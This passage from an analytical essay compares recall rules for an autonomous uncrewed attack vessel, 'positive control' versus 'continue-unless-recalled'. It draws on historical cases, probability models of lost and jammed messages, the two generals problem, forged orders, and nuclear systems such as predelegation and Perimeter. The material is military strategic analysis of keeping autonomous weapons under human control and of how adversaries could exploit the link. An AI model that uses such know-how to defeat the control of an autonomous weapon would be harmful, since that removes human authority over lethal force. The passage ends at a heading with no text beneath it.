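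Reporters concentrated on whether the planes were airborne, but that doesn't settle which rule applied, because Strategic Air Command's bombers flew for hours under positive control. We would need to know what the pilots would have done if they had heard nothing more, and none of these reports covers that. It is also unclear what was 10 minutes away. Fortune (2019) quoted Trump saying that the deaths would have come "probably within a half an hour after I said go ahead", which suggests that he was counting down to a launch or a final decision, with the explosions some time later.

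In either version the order reached everyone it had to reach, and the United States did not strike.

### The Israeli jets, 24 June 2025

A ceasefire between Israel and Iran came into effect on 24 June 2025. Israel's government reported that Iran then fired one missile at 7:06 a.m. and two more at 10:25 a.m., hurting no one. Israel Katz, the defence minister, ordered a retaliatory strike. The jets were already flying towards Iran when Trump tried to stop them, according to Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025). They appear to have been under a continue-unless-recalled rule, since their government had to change the order to attack in order to stop them.

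Trump wrote on social media, "BRING YOUR PILOTS HOME, NOW!" He then called the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. An Israeli official told Axios that Netanyahu refused to cancel the strike altogether because he thought Iran's violation needed some response. The two sides settled on a much smaller attack, in which Israel would cancel strikes on many targets and hit one radar system outside Tehran.

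The new orders reached the aircraft in time. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Netanyahu's office confirmed the air force had struck a radar installation near Tehran and had held off on further attacks after the call. Trump had announced that all the planes would turn round and that nobody would be hurt. L'Orient Today noted that accounts of the call conflicted. The Israeli version is more convincing, because Israel admitted to a strike that Trump had just said would not happen.

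This was therefore a partial recall. Trump's first post was not a recall signal in the sense used for the vessel, since an American president has no authority over Israeli pilots. The order that counted came from the Israeli government, which has political authority over Israeli strikes. A machine programmed to search the news for signs of peace could have made a serious mistake that morning. It would have found Trump demanding that it go home, and then announcing that it had, while its own government still wanted it to hit a target.

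### Why some orders arrived and others did not

| Case | What silence meant | Signal sent | Did it arrive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jablunkov Pass, 1939 | Carry on | Postponement, the evening before | Not to Herzner's team | Stale strike |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | No attack date until the go signal, then carry on | Go signal, six days before | Yes | Attack |
| Convoy U2A, 1944 | Carry on | Postponement, the day before | Only when aircraft delivered it | Turned back |
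| USS *Liberty*, 1967 | Keep to the old instructions | Order to move away, 11 hours before | Too late | 34 killed |
| Iran, 2019 | Disputed | Cancellation, 10 minutes before by Trump's account | Yes | No strike |
| Iran, 2025 | Apparently carry on | Smaller target list, with jets on the way | Yes | One radar site hit |

Late decisions caused less trouble than one might expect. The two changes of mind that came closest to the action, in 2019 and 2025, both took effect, while the *Liberty* missed an order that the Joint Chiefs had sent nearly 11 hours before the ship needed it. Herzner's team had a margin between these. By EBSCO's timing, Hitler changed his mind about eight and a half hours before the team crossed the border. Weapons and Warfare puts the order to stand down at 20:30, four and a half hours before the crossing.

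The route the order took seems to have mattered more. In 2019 and 2025 a leader spoke to people who could quickly pass a decision to the forces. The order to the *Liberty* had to travel through several headquarters, each of which had to issue its own message, and a clerk's mistake near the start delayed it by hours. Better radio equipment on the ship would not have solved this problem, because the ship did receive a message that referred to the missing one.

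The 1939 and 1944 failures look more like lost signals, although headquarters may have left Herzner off its list. In both cases most of the force stopped, and a commander who sees that can easily assume that the order has worked. The exception is hard to spot unless each unit has to reply. But a reply can give away a unit's position, which is why Nagumo's fleet stayed silent. Anyone designing the vessel would face the same choice. If the vessel acknowledges a recall, headquarters knows that it will not attack, but the enemy may learn where it is.

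The Sixth Fleet's order of 5 June missed the *Liberty* for another reason. The fleet commander made the right decision three days before the attack, but he addressed the order to the ships under his command, and the *Liberty* was not one of them. A vessel on a three-week voyage could easily pass from one command to another. If the old headquarters stops sending it orders before the new one starts, the vessel could miss a recall even though every radio is working.

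Late decisions still matter because the force that moves first has the least time to hear about them. Hitler postponed an invasion set for dawn, but Herzner's part of it began hours earlier. The slow convoys had to leave England before the forecast was clear. In these cases leaders were responding to a new treaty, a storm, a casualty estimate and a few missiles, all of which came while forces were already moving, so the leaders were not necessarily careless.

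Positive control would probably have stopped Herzner, who would have needed a go signal at the border and would not have received one. It might also have saved the *Liberty*. If her permission to stay near the coast had lapsed each day unless renewed, she would have moved out to sea during the confusion in Washington, though some intelligence would have been lost. But if each Normandy convoy had needed a fresh go signal in mid-Channel, U2A, which had just missed one message, could have missed that one as well, and a large part of the Utah Beach landing force would have been missing on the day of the invasion. Nagumo did need a go signal, and if he had missed it, Japan would have begun its war in Asia without attacking the American fleet.

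### What people on the spot did

The people in convoy U2A made the clearest contribution to a recall. They had missed the planned signal, so an aircraft dropped the order onto a ship's deck in a canister. They read it, judged it genuine and turned more than a hundred vessels round. The vessel in the 21-day example would have ignored the canister. Its designers could fit another way of receiving orders, such as a light signal from an aircraft or a short-range radio link, but they would have to plan for it before the vessel sailed, and each additional channel gives an enemy another one to imitate.

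Herzner's men are weaker evidence for human judgement, because they went ahead without confirmation and fought for hours before the war had started. According to Weapons and Warfare, Herzner became suspicious only when the expected German division failed to appear. A captured Polish officer told him that the two countries were not at war and suggested that he telephone his base, which ordered him home. The story may be embellished, but if it is roughly true, he recognised the mistake because another part of the plan had not happened. Engineers could give a machine a similar check, for example by telling it to stop if the forces due to arrive with it are missing. A person can notice a missing division without having a rule about it, although Herzner noticed too late to prevent the attack.

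The *Liberty*'s crew received an order that referred to another order they did not have. People can notice such a gap and ask for the missing message, and a machine could do the same if its designers gave it a way to ask. The crew had no time to benefit from asking, because the message arrived just before the attack.

Most of the people who changed the outcome in 2019 and 2025 were not at the scene. In 2019, Trump asked a general how many would die. In 2025, Netanyahu bargained over the target list while the jets were in the air, and the pilots could carry out the smaller attack he agreed to. If a recall signal could only have ended the mission, Netanyahu would have had to choose between the full strike and none. The vessel could accept a new target list by radio, but its software would then need to authenticate changes to its orders as well as an instruction to stop.

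People can also be worse than machines at obeying a recall. Yamamoto's officers objected to the idea of turning back after their aircraft had launched, and he felt he had to threaten their careers. A machine has no pride or resentment to make it resist, so it will turn back if it receives a valid recall and its software works.

### How much six cases can prove

Historians and reporters recorded these six cases because something went wrong, the operation was famous, or a president discussed it publicly. Histories rarely cover a convoy that turns back at the first signal, so three failures in six cases are not a reliable estimate of how often recalls fail. Cancelled operations that stayed secret are also missing, and including them could raise or lower the rate.

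None of the six cases was a wrongful abort. This probably has more to do with gaps in the records than with how rare such aborts are, since a unit that turns back because it heard nothing leaves little to investigate. The best evidence of wrongful aborts so far comes from exercises such as Strategic Air Command's Noah's Ark test.

The forces also differed from the vessel. Nearly all had crews, and the missiles in the 2019 plan never left their launchers. The Ukrainian sea drones that reportedly lost their Starlink satellite link near Crimea in 2022 were uncrewed, but nobody was trying to recall them. Most of the missions lasted hours or days. Nagumo's fleet, at 12 days, came closest to a three-week voyage, but it carried thousands of sailors, including radio operators listening for a single message.

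## How often would each rule go wrong over three weeks?

Six historical cases aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, but a small model can show what the rate depends on. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its inputs for a real uncrewed vessel. Its results matter less than how much they change when an input changes.

The 21-day voyage again has a contact window at noon each day, and the attack is at six in the evening on day 21. Suppose that the vessel receives each message with probability 0.95. General White, the Air Force chief of staff, reported in his 1958 memorandum, later published by the State Department, that 95% of aircraft got the go signal in the early tests. Suppose also, for now, that the windows are independent, so missing one message makes the vessel no more likely to miss the next.

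### If messages go missing at random

Under the strictest form of positive control, a single missed go signal ends the mission. If the vessel has a 95% chance of receiving each signal, its chance of receiving all 21 is 0.95^21, or about 34%. About two-thirds of the missions that leaders want to continue throughout would end in a wrongful abort. Even at 99% per window, only 81% of wanted missions would finish. For 95% to finish, the link would have to work in about 99.8% of windows.

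Allowing a few misses helps much more. If the vessel turns back only after two misses in a row, 95% of wanted missions finish, and if it waits for three in a row, 99.8% do. The chance of losing three particular messages in a row is one in 8,000, and a 21-day voyage has only 19 places where such a run could start. Even at the 77% success rate of Strategic Air Command's Noah's Ark test, 83% of missions would finish if the vessel waited for three misses in a row, compared with fewer than one in 200 under the strict rule.

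The drawback of the allowance is that the vessel's orders can be up to three days old instead of one. If a go signal arrives at noon on Monday and the leaders change their minds that afternoon, the vessel keeps its permission until noon on Thursday, when it misses its third signal.

Under continue-unless-recalled, a lost message matters only if it was a recall signal. If headquarters repeats the signal at every window and *R* windows remain, the chance that the vessel misses all of them is 0.05 to the power *R*. This chance is 5% with one window left, 0.25% with two and about 0.01% with three. The ceasefire in the example, signed on the morning of day 15, leaves seven windows, and the chance of missing all seven is one in 1.28 billion.

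When messages are lost at random, continue-unless-recalled therefore goes wrong far less often than strict positive control. One lost message is enough to make strict positive control fail, whereas a repeated recall fails only if every copy is lost. Strict positive control is also more likely to fail on a longer voyage, while a recall is more likely to get through if there is more time between the change of mind and the attack.

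But one in 1.28 billion is not believable for any radio. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes each loss has a separate cause. In the original example, the vessel missed all seven recall signals because of a single cause, jamming that began on day 14.

### If whole stretches go missing

Real message losses often share a cause. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels during a test off California and stopped operations for almost an hour, according to Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). If each vessel had independently missed 5% of messages, about one of the 24 would have been out of contact in any given window, and all 24 would almost never have been out of contact together. A Navy safety report on tests in April 2025 described another shared cause. Controlling several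 vehicles at once used so much data that the network had trouble holding a solid connection.

An hour-long failure would make the vessel miss at most one noon window, but some failures last much longer. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reported that on 13 and 14 October 2026 Ukrainian forces began losing satellite connections on equipment moving faster than about 160 km/h, and had to cancel some missions. Ukraine announced that full service had returned on 24 October, and CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* (2026) described more than a week of disruption. A ship would have been too slow to trigger that fault, but the episode suggests that a blackout could last ten days, which is more than three times the three-miss allowance and nearly half the voyage.

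Two imaginary links show how much the pattern of losses matters. Both deliver 95% of messages on average. The patchy link loses messages at random, as above. The blackout link works perfectly on 85% of voyages, but on the other 15% it delivers nothing for the last seven days, perhaps because the vessel has come within range of enemy jammers.

| | Patchy link | Blackout link |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted missions that finish if one miss causes an abort | 34% | 85% |
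| Wanted missions that finish if three misses in a row cause an abort | 99.8% | 85% |
| Recall signal missed, one window left | 5% | 15% |
| Recall signal missed, seven windows left | Less than one in a billion | 15% |

An engineer who knew only the average reliability could not tell these links apart. Strict positive control does better on the blackout link because the lost messages are concentrated in fewer voyages. The three-miss allowance, which nearly solved the problem of random losses, has no effect on a seven-day silence. Repeating the recall doesn't help either, because the blackout blocks all seven attempts.

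### How long should a vessel carry on in silence?

A vessel in a blackout has to decide using the age of its orders. Assume that silence carries no information, because the vessel can tell that its link is dead and would hear nothing whatever headquarters sent. Let the leaders withdraw their intent at a steady rate of *r* a day. After *t* silent days, the chance that they still want the attack is e^(−*rt*). Let *V* be the value of a wanted attack and *C* the cost of a stale strike, measured in the same units, and count turning back as zero. On average, attacking is then worth

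*V* e^(−*rt*) − *C* (1 − e^(−*rt*)).

This is positive as long as the chance that the leaders still want the attack is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*). Solving for *t* gives the longest silence after which the vessel should still attack:

*T* = ln(1 + *V*/*C*) / *r*

If the leaders have a 0.5% chance of changing their minds each day, the limit on silence is about 139 days when a stale strike does as much harm as a wanted attack does good. It falls to 19 days when the stale strike is 10 times as bad and two days when it is 100 times as bad. On this 21-day voyage, a vessel that lost contact on the day it sailed should still attack three weeks later if a stale strike would do less than about nine times as much harm as a wanted attack would do good.

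The rate matters just as much. The table gives the limit in days.

| Daily chance that the leaders change their minds | *C* = *V* | *C* = 10*V* | *C* = 100*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 19 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 9.5 | 1 |

No one has measured *r* for military orders, but the lengths of past wars give a rough guide. *How Does It End?*, an analysis of Uppsala Conflict Data Program data by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. If those endings were spread evenly within each period, a new war would have about a 1% chance of ending on each day of its first month and about a 0.12% chance on each day of the rest of the first year. The model's 0.5% falls between the two. A vessel sent out in the first week of a war should therefore carry on in silence for a much shorter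 time than one sent out in the sixth month, even against the same target.

The rate at which wars end both undercounts and overcounts the attacks that should be called off. Leaders can drop an attack while the war goes on, as Trump did in 2019 over a casualty estimate. A war can also end without an agreement that a late attack would break. CSIS found that 44% of the wars that ended within a month did so through a ceasefire or peace agreement, and only 24% of those that lasted between a month and a year ended in a ceasefire. The rate is also unlikely to be steady. It would jump when talks opened, and a vessel in a blackout would not receive that news.

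The ratio of *C* to *V* is harder still, because it is a political judgement about how a broken ceasefire compares with a burning fuel depot, and the answer may change during the voyage. But planners can't avoid choosing a ratio, because any time limit implies one. At 0.5% a day, a one-day limit in a known blackout implies that a stale strike is about 200 times as bad as a successful attack is good. A three-day limit implies about 66 times. Planners may well believe one of these figures, but they should be able to say which.

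### The two rules over 1,000 voyages

Including a withdrawal rate in the model lets us count both kinds of failure. At a rate of 0.5% a day, the leaders change their minds before the attack on about 100 of every 1,000 voyages.

| Failures per 1,000 voyages | Patchy link: wrongful aborts | Patchy link: stale strikes | Blackout link: wrongful aborts | Blackout link: stale strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
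| Positive control, one miss causes an abort | 593 | 0.4 | 135 | 1 |
| Positive control, three misses cause an abort | 2 | 10 | 135 | 9 |
| Continue-unless-recalled | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 6 |

On the patchy link, strict positive control prevents about one stale strike per 1,000 voyages compared with continue-unless-recalled, but loses 593 wanted missions. That is worthwhile only if a stale strike is about 600 times as bad as a successful attack is good. On the blackout link, it prevents about five stale strikes and loses 135 wanted missions, so a stale strike has to be only about 27 times as bad. The time-limit formula agrees, because at a ratio of 27 it allows seven and a quarter days of silence, exactly the time from the last contact at noon on day 14 to the attack.

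Surprisingly, the three-miss allowance causes more failures of both kinds than continue-unless-recalled, on both links. Most of its stale strikes happen when leaders change their minds after noon on day 19. Headquarters then has only two windows left in which to fall silent, and the vessel continues after two misses. On the patchy link, a recall sent in those windows would nearly always have got through. The allowance causes fewer stale strikes than continue-unless-recalled only when more than about a fifth of voyages end in a week-long blackout.

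Most of the 1.4 stale strikes under continue-unless-recalled on the patchy link come from the six hours between the last window and the attack, when no message could reach the vessel under either rule. Moving the last window to five in the evening would remove most of them without improving the radio.

### What three silent days reveal

The time-limit formula assumed that silence carried no information. When the vessel can't tell whether its link is dead, silence does carry information, and what it indicates depends on the rule.

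Under positive control, in a million cases where the vessel has just received a go signal, the leaders change their minds within three days in about 15,000, at the same 0.5% daily rate. If signal losses are independent, the vessel hears nothing at three noons running in about 5,300 of those 15,000 cases, mostly the ones where the leaders changed their minds on the first day. In the other 985,000 cases, headquarters is still sending, and random losses block all three signals in only about 120. So when the vessel has heard nothing for three days, there is a 98% chance that the leaders no longer want the attack, and turning back is almost certainly right.

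If there is also a 20% chance that a blackout covers all three windows, the vessel hears nothing in about 197,000 of the cases where headquarters is still sending, compared with about 7,200 where the leaders have changed their minds. After this silence, the chance that the leaders no longer want the attack falls from 98% to about 3.5%. Turning back after the same three silent windows would therefore abandon a wanted mission more than nine times in ten.

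Under continue-unless-recalled, silence is normal when nothing is wrong, so it is mildly reassuring. Before taking the silence into account, the chance that the leaders have changed their minds in three days is about 1.5%.

| Chance that the leaders have changed their minds, after three silent days | Independent losses only | 20% chance of a blackout as well |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | 98% | 3.5% |
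| Continue-unless-recalled | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Even a small chance of a blackout makes the inference unreliable. At 1%, the 98% drops to 35%, because a blackout on one voyage in 100 still causes three silent noons far more often than three separate accidents do. Improving the link's ordinary reliability makes little difference. Raising it from 95% to 99% per window, with the chance of a blackout still at 20%, moves the figure from 3.5% to 3.4%.

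This is why blackouts matter more than average reliability. Engineers can measure the average in a few weeks of peacetime trials, but the chance of a blackout depends on where the vessel goes and whether an enemy jams it, perhaps at the moment that suits the enemy best. Someone still has to estimate that chance before the vessel sails, because turning back after three silent days makes sense only if blackouts are rare or a stale strike would be very harmful.

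### The two generals problem

Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that headquarters and the vessel can't avoid all this by replying to each other until both are sure. The usual version of the proof concerns two generals. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) credited it to the database researcher Jim Gray.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack together they win, but if one attacks alone it loses. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know that, so he won't attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it has arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs a confirmation of his confirmation, and so on without end. Even if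 every messenger gets through, neither general ever becomes certain enough to attack.

Halpern and Moses proved that no cleverer exchange would work. Suppose that some plan succeeded with five delivered messages and no fewer. The general who sends the fifth can't know whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. Since the plan guarantees that both attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not he receives it, so four messages would have been enough. The same argument applies to the fourth message, then the third, and so on until the generals attack together without exchanging any messages, which is impossible because B would not know there was a plan.

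The generals lack *common knowledge*. For that, each must know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that he knows, and so on forever. Each delivered message adds at most one more level. *Common knowledge revisited* states that, for generals who insist on certainty, any correct procedure guarantees that neither ever attacks.

The problem arises when the vessel's attack has to match something headquarters does. Suppose a planned landing is safe only if the depot is burning, and the leaders want the depot burned only if the landing goes ahead. No exchange of messages can guarantee that both happen or neither does. Each rule for silence still allows one kind of mismatch. Under positive control, headquarters may land troops while the vessel is on its way home. Under continue-unless-recalled, the vessel may burn the depot after headquarters has cancelled the landing.

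Replies still reduce the doubt. If the vessel answers each recall signal it receives, and each message gets through 95% of the time, headquarters hears an answer about 90% of the time and then knows that the vessel has turned back. If no answer comes, it is about equally likely that the vessel missed the recall or that headquarters missed the reply. Repeating the exchange at later windows reduces that uncertainty if messages are lost at random, but helps little during a blackout.

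Another approach uses randomness and accepts some chance that the two ends will disagree. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analysed a method that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published in 1996. One end secretly picks a random number between 1 and *R*, the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in its messages. Each end counts how many levels deep its knowledge of the other goes, and attacks only if its count reaches the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the ends disagree only if one count has reached the secret number and the other is one short. The chance of this is at most 1 in *R*. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the same limit.

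Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better in the worst case, where an adversary chooses which messages to destroy but can't see the coin flips. With one round a day for 21 days, the worst-case chance of disagreement is 4.8%. Reducing it to 1% would take 100 rounds. A total blackout from the start produces no disagreement, but only because neither end attacks, which would also be the outcome under positive control.

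An expiring permission avoids part of the problem by using a clock instead of a message. When the leaders sign the ceasefire on the morning of day 15, headquarters stops sending go signals. With a three-miss allowance, headquarters knows without a reply that the vessel will have turned back by noon on day 17, provided that the vessel's clock and software work. Under continue-unless-recalled, if headquarters gets no reply, it has to wait until the evening of day 21 to find out whether the vessel heard the recall.

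## How could an enemy or a supplier exploit each rule?

The 1,000-voyage model treated blackouts as chance events. In a war, blackouts are often deliberate, and whether an enemy wants to cause one depends on the rule the vessel follows.

### What the target gains by jamming

Under positive control, an enemy can save its fuel depot without finding the vessel, by jamming go signals until the vessel turns back. Under continue-unless-recalled, the same jamming doesn't stop the vessel and can only block a recall that would have spared the depot.

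Suppose the enemy knows the rule and every message arrives unless the enemy jams the link. At the model's withdrawal rate, leaders call off about 10 missions in 100, but they might call off 60 if peace talks are going well.

| Attacks on the depot per 100 voyages | Link open | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control, leaders call off 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Continue-unless-recalled, leaders call off 10 | 90 | 100 |
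| Positive control, leaders call off 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Continue-unless-recalled, leaders call off 60 | 40 | 100 |

Under positive control, jamming always helps the target, and one successful jammer can turn back every vessel that depends on the link. Under continue-unless-recalled, jamming can help the target only if the link also carries something the vessel needs for the attack, such as the new position of a target that has moved. Otherwise it only blocks recalls, so it does more harm the closer the two sides are to a settlement.

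In the model, a blackout is equally likely under both rules. An enemy that knew the rule would jam more often under positive control, so the estimate of 135 wrongful aborts per 1,000 voyages on the blackout link may be too low. It would have reason to jam less under continue-unless-recalled, which would make the estimate of six stale strikes too high.

Some people, however, would want to block a recall. A faction in either government might oppose the peace terms, as might an ally or some of the attacker's own officers. On most voyages they would gain nothing by closing the link, because the leaders still want the attack. Around a ceasefire, closing it could be enough to cause a strike after the signing, and others might mistake the loss of contact for ordinary interference. The attacker's own officers are the most likely to know that the vessel exists and which rule it follows. Under positive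 control, closing the link would send the vessel home, so anyone trying to cause a strike would have to send it a false go signal, which is much harder.

### When the enemy doesn't know the rule

An enemy will rarely know what the vessel's software does in silence, but it can still estimate whether jamming would help. On the same assumptions, jamming reduces the expected number of attacks whenever the chance that the vessel is under positive control is greater than the chance that its leaders will call it off. If leaders call off 10 missions in 100, the enemy should jam if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the vessel would turn back in silence. If they call off 60, that chance must be more than 60%.

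A country whose vessels carry on when they hear nothing would like its enemies to know this, since it gives them a reason to leave the link open. But a country whose vessels turn back would also benefit from claiming that they carry on, so an enemy has little reason to believe either country.

The enemy may not know the vessel exists. Armies jam to stop drones and guided weapons or to disrupt each other's radio traffic, and a vessel at sea for three weeks could sail into jamming meant for something else. Under positive control, that jamming would end the mission by accident. Under continue-unless-recalled, the enemy could unknowingly block the recall that would have saved its own depot. Ignorance of the vessel is the best explanation for why the enemy in the 21-day example keeps jamming for six days after the ceasefire.

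The leaders who sent the vessel could tell the other side about it and ask for the jamming to stop. They would have to admit that a weapon was on its way during the talks, and the other side might sink it or empty the depot. Either would be better than a strike on outdated orders. But the other side might suspect that the request was a trick to open the link for other weapons, especially in the first days of a ceasefire.

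Jamming can also interfere with the jammer's own communications and give away its position, so an enemy might decide that one depot isn't worth three weeks of jamming.

### Forged orders

Someone who can imitate headquarters has more options than someone who can only block its signals. Under continue-unless-recalled, the target could stop the mission by forging a recall signal, which jamming could not do. Under positive control, the target has little need to forge one, because jamming would also stop the mission.

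Someone who wanted the attack to happen after the leaders had decided against it could forge a go signal. Under positive control, the forged signal could keep the vessel going when headquarters had deliberately stopped sending. Under continue-unless-recalled, the vessel keeps going without a go signal, so a forged one would matter only if the vessel had obeyed a recall and its software allowed a later message to reverse that recall.

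A forged go signal is more dangerous than a forged recall, because it can lead to an attack that no one in authority wants, while a forged recall leads to a wrongful abort. This is a reason to demand more proof for a go signal, as Strategic Air Command did when it made crews wait for a second order. Demanding less proof for a recall would help a genuine one get through, but would also make it easier for the target to forge one.

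Authentication prevents much of this. A digital signature can show that a message came from someone holding the right secret key and that nobody has changed it. If the signed message includes a date or serial number, the vessel can reject an old go signal that someone has recorded and resent. The vessel doesn't need the secret key to check signatures, so capturing the vessel would not let an enemy forge orders.

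Authentication works only on messages that arrive, so it does nothing against jamming. Strict checks can also reject genuine messages damaged in transit, which has the same effect as losing them.

A signature also cannot show that the sender still has the right to give orders. An officer who kept the key after a change of government could still produce a valid one. People inside the system can also weaken it. Thompson (2009) recounted in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a magazine article about nuclear command, that the US defence secretary ordered code locks on nuclear weapons in 1962. By this account, Strategic Air Command found the locks irritating and set every code to a string of zeros, and the Defense Department did not find out until 1977.

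### The sea drones near Sevastopol

A supplier can stop a mission without jamming or forging signals. In 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gave the first published account. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quoted an excerpt in which Musk secretly ordered his engineers to cut service within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had not deactivated anything, because Starlink had never been active there.

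Isaacson then corrected his account. He wrote that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk refused when they asked him to enable it for the attack. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Isaacson's publisher would change future editions of the book. The Washington Post, which had printed an adaptation, also issued a correction. As quoted by The Daily Wire, it said that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began, which conflicts slightly with Musk's claim that the service had never been on.

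Musk defended the refusal by saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune thought the correction suggested that Ukraine had tried to get the company to change the rules, rather than the other way round. Snopes (2023) read Musk's denial as, in effect, an admission that he had decided to prevent the attack. It also quoted an adviser to Ukraine's president, who blamed the lack of service for civilian deaths.

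The readings are compatible. Musk could have let the attack proceed and chose not to, but he did not cut off an attack that had been working. For the Ukrainian planners, the practical result was much the same as if he had. They had planned around a link that did not exist where they needed it, and a private company decided whether to provide it. An American ban on supplier shut-off, described later, is meant to address this kind of dependence.

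The drones needed the link to attack, so a supplier worried about escalation could stop them by withholding service, as it could under positive control. If an autonomous vessel is under continue-unless-recalled, a supplier with the same worry should keep the service on, because withholding it would not stop the attack and would prevent the vessel's own government from stopping it. A supplier that didn't know the vessel's rule could help restart a war by cutting the link to stay out of it.

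### Why nuclear planners gave orders for silence

Positive control gives an enemy an even stronger reason to cut the link when the mission is nuclear retaliation. If bombers go home unless Washington sends them on, an enemy that destroys Washington may save its own cities. If the plan is instead to act after contact is lost, the enemy would face retaliation anyway, so it would have less reason to start a war by attacking the leaders.

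One way to do this is to give commanders permission in advance, which nuclear planners call predelegation. Eisenhower authorised it in May 1957. Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed. They let top commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, use nuclear weapons in response to certain major attacks if they could not reach the president in time. The permission lasted only until they could communicate with him or his replacement. Bomber crews presumably still needed a go signal at the fail-safe point, but someone outside Washington could now authorise it.

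The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that silence alone did not trigger Strategic Air Command's instructions. They applied when procedures approved by the president had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and contact with the Joint Chiefs had been lost. What the commander could do next is still secret. The attack requirement mattered because routine faults regularly cut off the Pacific commander in Hawaii from Washington for part of the day. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the Atlantic commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached the target area.

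Eisenhower allowed only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and their existence did not become public until the early 1980s. The Soviet Union may have guessed that they existed, but a secret permission is a weak deterrent and was more useful as insurance in case deterrence failed.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for the same problem. Its official name was Perimeter, though some called it Dead Hand, and it entered service in 1985. Thompson's article drew on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build the system.

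By this account, a senior official had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet territory. If it found them, it tested the communication links to the General Staff, the Soviet military's central headquarters. If a link still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. If they decided to launch, rockets would fly over the country and radio the order to the surviving missiles.

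Perimeter distinguished a working link that carried no order from a dead one, and it treated a dead link as grounds for action only after evidence of nuclear explosions. The vessel, by contrast, may not be able to tell whether headquarters is silent by choice, and jamming near an enemy coast doesn't show whether the vessel's own government has survived.

Former Soviet officers disagree about whether the last step, the launch itself, needed a human decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Yarynich said that the high command had rejected every fully automatic design and that the officers in the bunker could launch but did not have to. Asked what he would do in their place, he said he didn't know. Both men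 said the system stayed off except in a crisis.

The Soviet government did not tell even its arms negotiators about Perimeter. Thompson attributed this partly to fear that the Americans would learn to disable it. But Yarynich and another insider, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told him that its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in 1983, planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader could turn on Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning was real, knowing that retaliation was certain. Positive control had similarly let American leaders wait. Both men had an interest in presenting the system as a safety measure, but the secrecy fits their explanation better than it fits a plan to frighten Washington.

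North Korea published its threat in a 2022 law. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes its provision for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the leader's command and control. This is a clearer deterrent than Perimeter was, but it is also more dangerous, because the strike doesn't require a nuclear explosion or a loss of contact. A conventional attack near the leadership might be enough to trigger it.

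### Why the reason seldom applies to a conventional mission

The fuel depot is not worth a threat of this kind. If the enemy saves it by jamming, the country that sent the vessel still has its government and the rest of its forces, so its leaders can retaliate or order another attack. The threat also can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about the vessel.

Leaders' wishes are harder to predict when communications are jammed during a conventional voyage than after a nuclear attack has destroyed the capital, when a planner can at least guess that the dead leaders would have wanted retaliation. During the voyage, the leaders are almost certainly alive and may be negotiating, so acting on silence risks overruling them.

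The argument is stronger for a country that expects an enemy to kill its leaders at the start of a conventional war. Iran prepared for this with "Mosaic Defense", which gives local commanders authority to strike so that the armed forces can keep fighting (Washington Examiner, *Iranian drones strike Oman oil depot despite countries' friendly relations*). The policy did not deter American and Israeli forces from killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of their 2026 offensive.

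It may also have led to an attack that the surviving government did not want. After a strike on a port in Oman, a country friendly to Iran, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the attack "was not our choice". NDTV quoted him describing military units as isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran's General Staff contradicted him, denying that any Iranian military action had targeted Omani territory or ports, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). Araghchi had reason to blame local commanders, since this spared his government a quarrel with Oman, and Oman could not easily check whether he was telling the truth.

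## Can one mission use both rules?

A mission can follow one rule on the way out and the other near the target, as Strategic Air Command's bombers did on either side of the fail-safe point. Designers can combine the two rules for an uncrewed vessel in at least four ways.

### Four mixed designs

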